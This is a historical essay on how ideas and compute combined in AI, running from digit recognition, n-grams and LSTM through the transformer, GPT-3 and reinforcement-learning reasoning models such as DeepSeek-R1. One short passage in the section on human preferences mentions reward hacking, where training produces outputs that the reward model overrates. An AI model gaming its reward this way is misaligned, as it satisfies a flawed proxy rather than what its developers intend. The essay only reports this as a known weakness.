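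The simulated digits are a bigger problem, because they were probably easier to read than the real ones. In 1992 Simard, Le Cun and Denker had two members of their group label the postal test set by hand, and reported an error rate of 2.5%, or about 50 digits, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*. They called the test set extremely difficult, and noted that methods with under 0.5% error on other digit tasks barely got below 4% on this one. A 60% cut from the original 102 errors would leave about 40, fewer than people made. That is hard to believe, especially since the companion paper of 1989 traced about half of its network's errors to badly separated digits and another quarter to wrong labels, which better training methods can't do much about.

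On the real digits, much of the available improvement came within a few years. By 1992 the group's best network had an error rate of 3.3%. Simard and colleagues reached 2.6%, almost the human figure, without a neural network. Their program compared each new digit with thousands of stored examples, allowing for small shifts, rotations and changes in stroke thickness.

Someone could repeat Karpathy's exercise on real postal digits, which do not seem to be lost after all. Stanford distributes a set from the AT&T group with the same split of 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. The set may not match the original exactly, because a description at Florida State University says the surviving images have had their slant removed, and the 1989 paper doesn't mention that step. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2024), a set of teaching notebooks, already takes students through Karpathy's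 steps.

So the 60% probably overstates what later ideas would have done for the 1989 postal system. But it also leaves out the benefit of ideas that a network this small cannot use. Karpathy mentions residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the error signal can pass through many layers, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. Both mainly help keep large networks stable during training. The miniature transformer's failure shows the same limitation, because results on these digits give no sign that the transformer was an important invention.

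Karpathy also did not train a larger network in this exercise. His view that further gains needed a bigger computer is a reasonable judgement from experience, but the evidence for it comes from other work.

### The same design in 2012

By the mid-1990s banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques. At one point the networks read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But the networks did badly on larger and more complicated images, and many researchers moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier method that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes.

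Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, thought the field had too little data. In 2007 she began to build ImageNet, a collection that grew to 14 million labelled pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. She and her student Jia Deng first planned to hire undergraduates, but worked out that the labelling would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years. From 2010 she ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won the first two contests, but the 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 one, so the huge dataset had done little for the methods then in favour.

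In the 2012 contest, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right category was among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up 26.2%.

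As Understanding AI points out, AlexNet's layout differed little from that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s. It had eight layers, one more than a LeCun network from 1998, but 60 million weights instead of 60,000. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained it on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia made for video games. A GPU does many small calculations at once, as training a neural network requires, and Nvidia's CUDA software had let programmers use GPUs for work other than graphics since 2006. Training on the two GPUs was hundreds of times faster than it would have been on an ordinary processor.

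AlexNet had new methods as well as a new scale. It used ReLU, whose slope is 1 for every positive input, because tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, which slows training. ReLU made little difference in Karpathy's small network, but speed mattered far more in one with 60 million weights. AlexNet also used dropout, then a very recent technique, to reduce the overfitting that so many weights make likely.

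The third novelty was Krizhevsky's GPU code, which is hard to classify as either an idea or compute. Anyone could buy the chips, but somebody had to make them useful for convolutional networks. Sutskever recalled in the *Ilya Sutskever* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had expected backpropagation to work, and doubted only whether there was enough compute for a convincing result. Krizhevsky's very fast code removed that doubt.

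Souza et al. (2025) argue in *How small is big enough* that labelled datasets let researchers realise the potential of twentieth-century neural networks once computing power was no longer the main bottleneck. AlexNet fits this well. LeCun could not have trained it in the early 1990s, even with dropout and ReLU, because no chip was fast enough and nobody had collected the pictures. AlexNet is also a better example of a backlog than backpropagation was, because the Toronto group did not have to reinvent the convolutional network. LeCun had published it, had worked with Hinton as a young researcher, and was in the audience in Florence when Krizhevsky presented the result.

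LeCun told the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that companies were widely using convolutional networks for image recognition within months after the networks became popular in 2013.

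## Predicting the next word, from Shannon to GPT-3

Neural networks took over language processing several years after they took over image recognition, using a design that differs more from the networks of the 1990s than AlexNet did. But developers train language models to predict the next piece of a text, and the statistics behind that task go back to 1913, thirty years before McCulloch and Pitts described their artificial neuron.

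### Counting letters and words

In January 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov presented a count of letters in Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (Hayes, 2013) recounts that he took the first 20,000 letters, leaving out spaces and punctuation, and counted 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants. If each letter were independent of the one before it, about 3,731 pairs of neighbouring letters should have been two vowels, but he counted only 1,104. The next letter was a vowel about 13% of the time after a vowel and 66% of the time after a consonant.

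Markov was testing a theory of probability, not trying to understand language. His rival Pavel Nekrasov had claimed that the law of large numbers, by which averages settle down as observations accumulate, holds only for independent events. Since crime statistics follow the law, Nekrasov concluded that people's acts must be independent and therefore free. Markov had already proved that the law also holds for many chains of linked events. The poem gave him his first real data for testing the theory, according to Link's *Traces of the Mouth* (2006), and he did not comment on what the counts meant for language.

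Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, used such statistics to produce text. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treated a writer as a random process that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the previous ones. To imitate the letter pairs of English, Shannon opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he found the same letter, and wrote down the one after it. Repeating this gave strings such as "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE ST BE". When he used whole words instead of letters, the output included the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable. He stopped there because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

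Shannon had made an n-gram model, with n equal to 2. An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from the n − 1 words before it, using only counts:

P(w | h) = count(h followed by w) / count(h)

Here h stands for the preceding words and w for a candidate next word. If "cup of" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "cup of tea" occurs 80 times, a trigram model (n = 3) gives "tea" a probability of 0.4 after "cup of".

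Longer contexts should give better predictions, but the table grows much too fast. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million different two-word contexts and a trillion three-word contexts. Most of those never occur in practice, but many ordinary ones are so rare that a given collection of text doesn't contain them, which leaves the model nothing to count. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), which is still too few to include each of a trillion contexts even once.

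### How predictable English is

Shannon also used a person to find out how good the best possible predictor would be. In his *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and heard the right answer after each mistake. The subject got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could go in more directions.

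Shannon measured predictability in bits. A symbol to which the predictor gave probability p counts as −log₂ p bits, which is the pretraining error in different units. Someone with no knowledge of English would treat the 26 letters and the space as equally likely, so each would count as log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. In a larger experiment, his subject saw 100 letters of a biography of Thomas Jefferson and guessed the next letter until the guess was right. The first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases. From the number of guesses each letter took, Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the reader knows the previous 100.

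For Shannon, this was a result about communication. The more predictable a message is, the fewer bits a telegraph line has to carry, because an identical predictor at the other end can fill in the rest. But the result also gave later researchers a human score to aim for.

### Speech recognition

Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM put n-gram models to practical use in the 1970s. A speech recogniser has to choose between phrases that sound almost alike, such as "ice cream" and "I scream". Jelinek's group treated this as a problem in probability and looked for the words that maximise

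P(sounds | words) × P(words)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the recording. The second is a language model, which strongly favours "ice cream" after "a bowl of". Researchers can build it from text alone, without recordings or hand-written grammar rules.

The group soon ran into the missing counts. After training on 1.5 million words of patents about lasers, it found that nearly a quarter of the three-word sequences in further patents from the same collection were new. Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer dealt with this by mixing in the shorter contexts:

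P(w | u, v) = λ₃ · c(u, v, w)/c(u, v) + λ₂ · c(v, w)/c(v) + λ₁ · c(w)/N

where c counts occurrences, N is the number of words in the collection, and the three λs add up to 1. If the three-word sequence is missing, the pair and the single word still provide an estimate.

With enough text, such statistical methods came surprisingly close to Shannon's human range. A team at IBM measured 1.75 bits per character with a trigram model in 1992. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* cites a figure of 1.22 for a model that Ronald Rosenfeld described in 1996, and remarks that it was unclear whether the problem had been solved, because the human benchmark was uncertain. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different kinds of text. Still, Rosenfeld's model could not answer a question or translate a sentence. The scores probably hide this difference from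 humans because they average over all letters, and most letters follow from spelling and stock phrases. A predictor can therefore score well while knowing very little about the subject of the text. These scores gave a researcher in 1996 little reason to expect GPT-3.

### Words as vectors

Counting also treats every word as unrelated to every other. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal pointed out that reading a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom should make a similar one about a dog running in a room seem more likely. An n-gram model can't make that connection because it stores the two sentences under different entries.

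Their network gave each word a vector, a list of numbers (30 in one version). To predict a word, the network joined the vectors of the four words before it, passed them through a hidden layer, and produced a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Backpropagation adjusted the vectors along with the weights. Words that occur in similar places, such as "cat" and "dog", ended up with similar vectors, so what the network learned about one carried over to the other. The vectors also take up little space. At 30 numbers per word, a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs 300,000 numbers, however many words of context the network uses.

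Bengio's group reported its results as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per word. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On a collection of about a million words, the best neural model, averaged with a trigram model, had a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. On 14 million words of news, the gap was smaller, 109 against 117. Training the neural model for five passes through the news text took three weeks on 40 processors, whereas counting n-grams took little computation. An engineer in 2003 had good reason to keep using n-gram models and work on collecting more text.

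The separate parts of this model were older. In 1986, Hinton had trained a network that learned vectors for the members of two families, and by 1995, Schmidhuber's group had a neural network that predicted text.

### Recurrent networks and the vanishing gradient

The Montreal network still saw only a fixed number of preceding words. A recurrent network has no such limit in principle, because it reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. If xₜ is the vector of the current word and sₜ₋₁ the summary so far, the new summary is

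sₜ = tanh(W · sₜ₋₁ + U · xₜ)

where training sets the weight matrices W and U. To train it, backpropagation goes back through the text word by word. At every step it multiplies the error signal by the recurrent weight and by the slope of the tanh curve. With the values from the earlier two-weight example, 0.5 and 0.786, the factor is 0.393. Over 20 words that factor shrinks the signal to less than a hundred-millionth of its size, so the network can't learn that a word 20 places back mattered. Factors above 1 make the signal explode instead.

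Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, analysed this vanishing-gradient problem in his diploma thesis of 1991. The two of them published a remedy, long short-term memory (LSTM), in 1997. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write the version now in use as

cₜ = rₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · zₜ
sₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The memory c changes mainly by addition. The network computes three "gates", numbers between 0 and 1, from the current word and its previous output. They determine how much of the old memory to keep (r), how much of the new input z to add (i) and how much of the memory to pass on (o). When r is 1, the error signal is multiplied by 1 at each step back through the memory, so it doesn't fade. The 1997 design in effect fixed r at 1. Felix Gers and others in Schmidhuber's group made r adjustable in 1999 and 2000 so that the network could forget.

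LSTM is a good example of an idea that became practical only once computers improved. In *Deep Learning*, a history of his group's work, Schmidhuber (2019) recalls that reviewers rejected a first version in 1995. In the early 2000s the group showed that LSTM could learn artificial languages that older statistical models could not, but he says compute then had to become a thousand times cheaper. Google used LSTM for speech recognition on Android phones from 2015 and for translation from 2016, and by 2017 Facebook's LSTM system was producing more than 30 billion translations a week. Unlike the inventors of backpropagation before 1986, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had readers who used their published design.

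### Attention

A neural translator of 2014 consisted of two recurrent networks. One read the source sentence and encoded it as a single vector, from which the other wrote the translation. The vector had the same length however long the sentence was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed length was the bottleneck. They kept a vector for every source word, and before writing each word of the translation, their network calculated how much each source word mattered and took a weighted average of the vectors. Their system translated English into French about as well as the best existing system, which pieced translations together from a table of phrases. The network mostly gave the most weight to the source words that a bilingual person would have matched to the word being written.

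*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by a team mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, which kept attention but removed the recurrent network. It uses attention to relate the words of a text to one another. Cheng and others had tried attention within a single text the year before, but until the transformer, researchers had nearly always used attention with a recurrent network.

A transformer multiplies each word's vector by three trained matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what the word needs from its context, the key describes what a word has to offer, and the value is the content it passes on. In "the cup fell off the shelf and it broke", the query of "it" should match the key of "cup". *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

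Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the number of entries in a key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. The softmax function takes the exponential of each resulting score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

In an example with one query and two words, let the query be (1, 0), the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the values (10, 0) and (0, 10). Then d is 2.

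- scores: (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1 and (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0
- divided by √2: 0.707 and 0
- exponentials: 2.03 and 1, which add up to 3.03
- weights: 2.03/3.03 ≈ 0.67 and 1/3.03 ≈ 0.33
- output: 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.33 × (0, 10) = (6.7, 3.3)

Dividing by √d matters more in real models, where keys have many entries. Without it, the scores would grow with the number of entries, and softmax would put almost all the weight on one word early in training, when the choice is still arbitrary.

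A transformer does this many times. Each layer has several attention "heads", each with its own matrices, followed by an ordinary two-layer network, with residual connections around each part. Attention alone ignores word order, so the design also adds information about each word's position.

### Why the transformer trains faster

An LSTM must process a text in order, because its gates at each step depend on the previous step's output. A thousand words therefore take a thousand consecutive steps, even on a chip with thousands of processors. Developers can run several texts in parallel, but memory limits how many.

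In a transformer, the computation at one position doesn't depend on the result at the previous position in the same layer. During training the whole text is known in advance, so the chip can compute all the queries, keys and values at once, then all the comparisons in one large matrix multiplication. A "mask" sets the weights on later words to zero, so the network can't copy the answer. The network trains on a thousand predictions in one pass, and the number of consecutive steps depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text. *Attention Is All You Need* reported a new record in translation after as little as twelve hours of training on eight GPUs.

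The drawback, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is that comparing all pairs of words takes work that grows with the square of the text's length. Doubling a text from one thousand words to two thousand raises the number of pairs from one million to four million. The speed advantage also applies mainly to training, because a transformer still has to write one token before it can start on the next.

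The transformer was a new idea whose main benefit was to use existing hardware better, so it is hard to attribute the gain to ideas or compute alone. On a single processor that could do only one thing at a time, the transformer might well have been the worse choice for long texts, because its computation grows with the square of the text's length.

### The fast weight networks of 1991

Schmidhuber says he published the first kind of transformer in March 1991, 26 years before Google's. The claim got new attention in June 2026, when David Ha of Sakana AI wrote a preface to Schmidhuber's latest essay on it. Ha writes that "virtually every core building block" of modern systems appeared within a few months of 1991, as quoted in akmaier's newsletter article *Five Months in Munich* (2026).

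In an ordinary network the weights stop changing when training ends. Schmidhuber proposed a pair of networks in which a slow one keeps rewriting the weights of a fast one as the input arrives, so that those weights serve as short-term memory. In one version, the slow network produces two vectors for each input, now known as the key k and the value v, and adds their outer product to the fast weights. (The outer product is the table of all products of an entry of v with an entry of k.) In modern notation,

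Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ  and  yₜ = Wₜqₜ

where q is the query and y the output. Written out, yₜ is the sum of all the values so far, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that this is exactly what attention computes if one leaves out the softmax.

The example above confirms it. Storing the two pairs gives a matrix W with 10 in the top left and bottom right corners and zeros elsewhere, and W times the query (1, 0) is (10, 0). Attention without softmax multiplies the first value by its score of 1 and the second by its score of 0, then adds the results, which also gives (10, 0). Schmidhuber co-wrote the 2021 paper, so he has an interest in the result, but the algebra is short and easy to check.

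The proof leaves out softmax, which lets a transformer single out one item among many similar ones in a way that fast weights of this kind cannot. Suppose a third word has the key (0.6, 0.8). For the query (1, 0), the fast weights blend the first and third values in the ratio 1 to 0.6. Lengthening the query to (10, 0) makes both contributions ten times as large, so the ratio stays the same. With softmax, the longer query gives the first word a weight of 0.94 and the third only 0.06. Schlag and colleagues also show that, because the fast weight matrix has a fixed size, the stored items start to interfere with one another once it holds more pairs than a key has entries. A standard transformer keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the text.

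The 1991 equations also differ in smaller ways. They passed the fast weights through an activation function and used the input itself as the query, so the match is exact only after two adjustments. They also lacked most other parts of the 2017 design, such as multiple heads. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original idea was broader than linear transformers, since the fast network could have any structure.

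"Linear transformers" replace the softmax with something simpler, so comparing them with standard transformers is a practical test of how much the softmax matters. The computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text, as it did for Schmidhuber's network. He says that in 1991 no journal would have accepted a network whose computation grew with the square of the length. But Irie and Gershman report that plain linear transformers perform well below standard ones, and Irie worked on fast weights with Schmidhuber, so he had no reason to understate their performance.

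If equivalent mathematics were enough to establish an invention, the credit would go back further than 1991. Irie and Gershman trace the same algebra to work on perceptrons by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964, and Karl Steinbuch described memories that store associations in a matrix in 1961. Schmidhuber answers that those systems followed fixed rules, whereas his learned by gradient descent what to store. That real advance gives him a strong claim to linear attention but a much weaker one to the transformer, whose inventors started from the attention used in translation. Jimmy Ba and colleagues noticed the link between fast weights and attention in 2016, but the full derivation for linear transformers came only after the transformer had succeeded. As with backpropagation, the earlier work existed, but the field reached much the same result by another route.

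Later work fits Andreessen's idea of a backlog better. Developers want to avoid the quadratic growth in computation, and several recent designs that do so, including Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, are fast weight networks with improved rules for updating the matrix. One such rule looks up the value stored under a key and adds only the correction, which is a new use of Widrow and Hoff's 1960 learning rule.

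### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2017 Alec Radford and others at OpenAI trained an LSTM for a month on four GPUs to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units learned to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had given it any labels. This hinted that a model could learn other things by predicting text. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, was a transformer with about 100 million weights. Its developers trained it to predict the next token and then trained it further for each task.

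GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on about eight million web pages. This time the researchers skipped the extra training and arranged the input so that the natural continuation was the answer. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article, because people on the internet write that before a summary. The summaries were rudimentary and the translations into French were poor, but the model produced both without any change to its weights.

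OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was mainly a larger version of GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that it has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that the design was the same except for a change in the attention pattern. Training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, using the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token.

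The researchers tested GPT-3 with only an instruction ("zero-shot"), with an instruction and one example ("one-shot"), and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). A few-shot prompt for translation might list some English words with their French equivalents and end with an English word for the model to translate. The weights stay fixed throughout, but the model computes different keys and values from each prompt, and later tokens can draw on them. In that respect, the prompt does what Schmidhuber intended fast weights to do.

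Averaged over 42 tests, performance improved steadily with model size when the prompt contained no examples, and faster when it contained many. Larger models were better at picking up a task from the prompt. The change was sharpest in arithmetic, where GPT-3, given examples, added two-digit numbers almost without error, while a version with 13 billion weights got about half right. Memorization doesn't explain this well, at least for longer sums, because the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17. But GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It also often failed to follow instructions, a problem OpenAI reduced in later versions by training them with rewards.

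Almost everything that went into GPT-3 had been published by 2017. Shannon had described the prediction task and the measure of error, backpropagation had been well known since 1986, word vectors were at least 17 years old, and attention and the transformer were recent. But nobody had known that a single model trained only to predict the next word would do dozens of different tasks on request. Shannon had set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", Jelinek wanted a component for a speech recogniser, and the transformer was developed mainly to improve translation.

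Andreessen could fairly reply that this discovery needed no new method after 2017, only a much larger model. But in OpenAI's experiments, smaller models with the same design and training text gained far less from examples. Someone with all the right papers in 2017 but only a small computer would have had no good way to find out what the methods in them could do.

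## Learning from reward, from checkers to reasoning models

A network trained only to predict text learns what people tend to write, whether or not it is true or helpful. Developers correct for this with reinforcement learning, which is almost as old as AI research. For most of its history, researchers developed it on games and rarely applied it to language.

The main difficulty in learning from reward is delay. A player who loses after forty moves learns that something went wrong, but not which moves were responsible. Backpropagation doesn't solve this problem, because it calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to the error in one output, not how much each move contributed to the loss.

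### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described an early solution. Samuel worked at IBM and studied machine learning in his spare time. His program usually looked at least three moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked back to the best move on the assumption that the opponent would also choose well. The score was a weighted sum of features such as mobility. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, plus a fixed term for the difference in pieces.

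The program learned the weights without anyone labelling moves as good or bad. It relied on the fact that a score matters less the further ahead the program looks, because more of the game has been played out. After each move, it compared the score it had given the previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour.

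Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Only Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, and if it won, Beta took over those weights. After 28 games, people described the program as "a better-than-average player", although it still couldn't win with two kings against one.

A program trained only to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones could succeed by scoring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight of the piece advantage himself.

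The encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* credits Arthur Samuel with the first successful use of reinforcement learning and says his program once beat one of America's best players. That win makes the program look stronger than it was, because Samuel admitted in his 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that it still could not outplay masters. He had also considered training neural networks by reward and punishment. He expected that approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but in 1959 he judged that practical ones were a long way off.

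### Temporal differences

Samuel's method worked, but for almost thirty years nobody had a good theory of why. Richard Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, separated it from the game and proved that it converges to the right predictions in some special cases. In its simplest form, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the estimated chance of winning from position s, s′ is the next position, and α is the step size. Suppose a program values a position at 0.5, its successor at 0.7, and α is 0.1. The new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of V(s′), and over many games the information spreads back to earlier positions. The rule is Widrow and Hoff's from 1960, with the next prediction in place of the correct answer.

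Learning from another guess can work better than learning from the true result, even when that result will soon be available. Sutton gives the example of a player who knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In the next game, a new position leads to that bad one, but the player gets lucky and wins. A method that learns only from results would rate the new position as a winner. A temporal-difference method would instead move the new position's estimated chance of winning towards 0.1, which is more sensible because it draws on all the earlier games.

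In 1989 Christopher Watkins extended the idea from positions to actions. His method, Q-learning, estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. A program with good Q values can take the action with the highest value without predicting what that action will do.

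As with backpropagation, people kept discovering these ideas independently. In *From teaching machines to teaching people* (Scallan, 2026), the computer scientist Michael Littman says that as a student in the 1980s he wrote a program that learned noughts and crosses from feedback. He found out only in 1988, from a colleague, that this was called reinforcement learning and that Sutton had just published a paper on it.

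### From backgammon to Go

Gerald Tesauro of IBM soon combined temporal differences with backpropagation in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, explains that its network took in a position as 198 numbers and estimated the chance of winning. Backpropagation used the difference between successive estimates as the error. The first version started with random weights and almost no knowledge of backgammon, and its early games could last thousands of moves. After 300,000 games against itself, it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert moves. Later versions added expert features and a short look-ahead, and trained on up to 1.5 million games. They reached the level of the best human players, who changed how they play some openings as a result.

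Researchers took only a few years to combine the two ideas in TD-Gammon, but much longer to get similar results in many other games. In work published in 2013 and 2015, DeepMind combined Q-learning with a convolutional network, which learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had one network to suggest moves and another to estimate the chance of winning, and it used both to guide a search through possible continuations. It learned first from human games and then from games against itself.

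Littman says this deep reinforcement learning departs in many ways from the earlier research, because researchers now apply a lot of compute and see what works. He thinks it has made the old problems "more solved in a practical sense" without making them better understood.

### Policy gradients and human preferences

Reasoning models owe more to another branch of the field, policy gradients, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Ronald Williams, who had co-written the 1986 backpropagation paper, published the basic method, REINFORCE, in 1992:

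w ← w + α(r − b) · ∂ log π(a)/∂w

Here π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, r is the reward, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. The update makes the action more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The rule doesn't need the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from anywhere, including a game's result or a person's opinion. It also works for language models without modification, because they already produce a probability for every possible next token.

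In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's opinions as the reward. They showed people pairs of short video clips, for instance of a simulated robot, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

and the scores then served as rewards. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip. OpenAI later used the same approach to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), developers used reinforcement learning on language models mainly for such purposes until OpenAI's o1.

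The weakness of this approach is that the reward model only approximates human judgement. Long training tends to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

### Rewards for correct answers

In mathematics and programming, a simple check can replace the reward model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, but OpenAI published little about its training. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers took a pretrained model with 671 billion weights and asked it to write out its reasoning before the answer. A program then checked the answer against the known solution, or ran the code on test cases. The developers gave equal weight to rewards for accuracy and for the right format, but did not reward the reasoning itself.

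The training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt each question several times and uses the group's average as the baseline. If a model makes eight attempts and gets two right:

- rewards: 1 for the two correct attempts, 0 for the other six
- mean reward: 2/8 = 0.25
- correct attempts: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- wrong attempts: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.43, gives +1.73 and −0.58. The update makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. A useful step in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the mistake that made it fail. Over many attempts, such undeserved penalties should largely cancel out.

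DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts per question and trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek fixed most of these problems in the released model, R1, by adding worked examples and further rounds of training.

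This method compares whole attempts with one another and never estimates the value of a half-finished one, so it involves no temporal-difference learning. In that sense R1 descends more from Williams's 1992 rule, REINFORCE, than from Samuel's program. DeepSeek also tried a search like AlphaGo's, guided by a network that estimated the value of partial answers. It didn't scale, because there are far more ways to continue a text than a board game, and the developers could not train a good enough value network. Rewarding individual reasoning steps also brought too little benefit to justify the extra computation. In 2020, someone ranking the old ideas by their record would probably have put AlphaGo's search well above REINFORCE.

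### Why it did not work earlier

The basic rule dates from 1992 and GPT-3 from 2020. The delay was probably due to the lack of a pretrained model that could solve hard problems some of the time. If all eight attempts in the example fail, the mean is 0, every attempt scores 0, and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. With a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts would contain a correct answer.

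DeepSeek's failures support this explanation. The same training brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME for two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, which began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. It worked on models with 32 billion weights or more. It also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. That model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version tuned to follow instructions. Its base model came out before o1, so it can't have learned the skill from the output of reasoning models.

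Researchers also had to discover that models do better when they write out their steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists several advances from 2021 and 2022 that helped lead to reasoning models, including prompting models to write intermediate steps, taking the most common of several answers, and STaR, which trained a model on the explanations it had written that led to correct answers. None of these required a new theory of reinforcement learning. The exact algorithm may not matter much either, since Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that six popular variants performed about equally well.

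More work on REINFORCE in the 1990s would not have produced a reasoning model, because the model it needed as a starting point did not exist until research on a different idea had progressed.

### New abilities or existing ones

If a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn, training with rewards may only make it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure known as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

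An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model (one with pretraining only) solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45%, and the base model's is 6%. With 128 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average rises to 96%, while the trained model's rises to 50%.

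Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The researchers read the reasoning behind the rare correct answers to the hardest questions and found at least one sound solution to most of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. They concluded that training had made the models more efficient but added no new reasoning, and had even narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

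*ProRL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that much longer training produced strategies that the base model did not find even with extensive sampling. The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because nobody knows exactly what was in these models' pretraining data.

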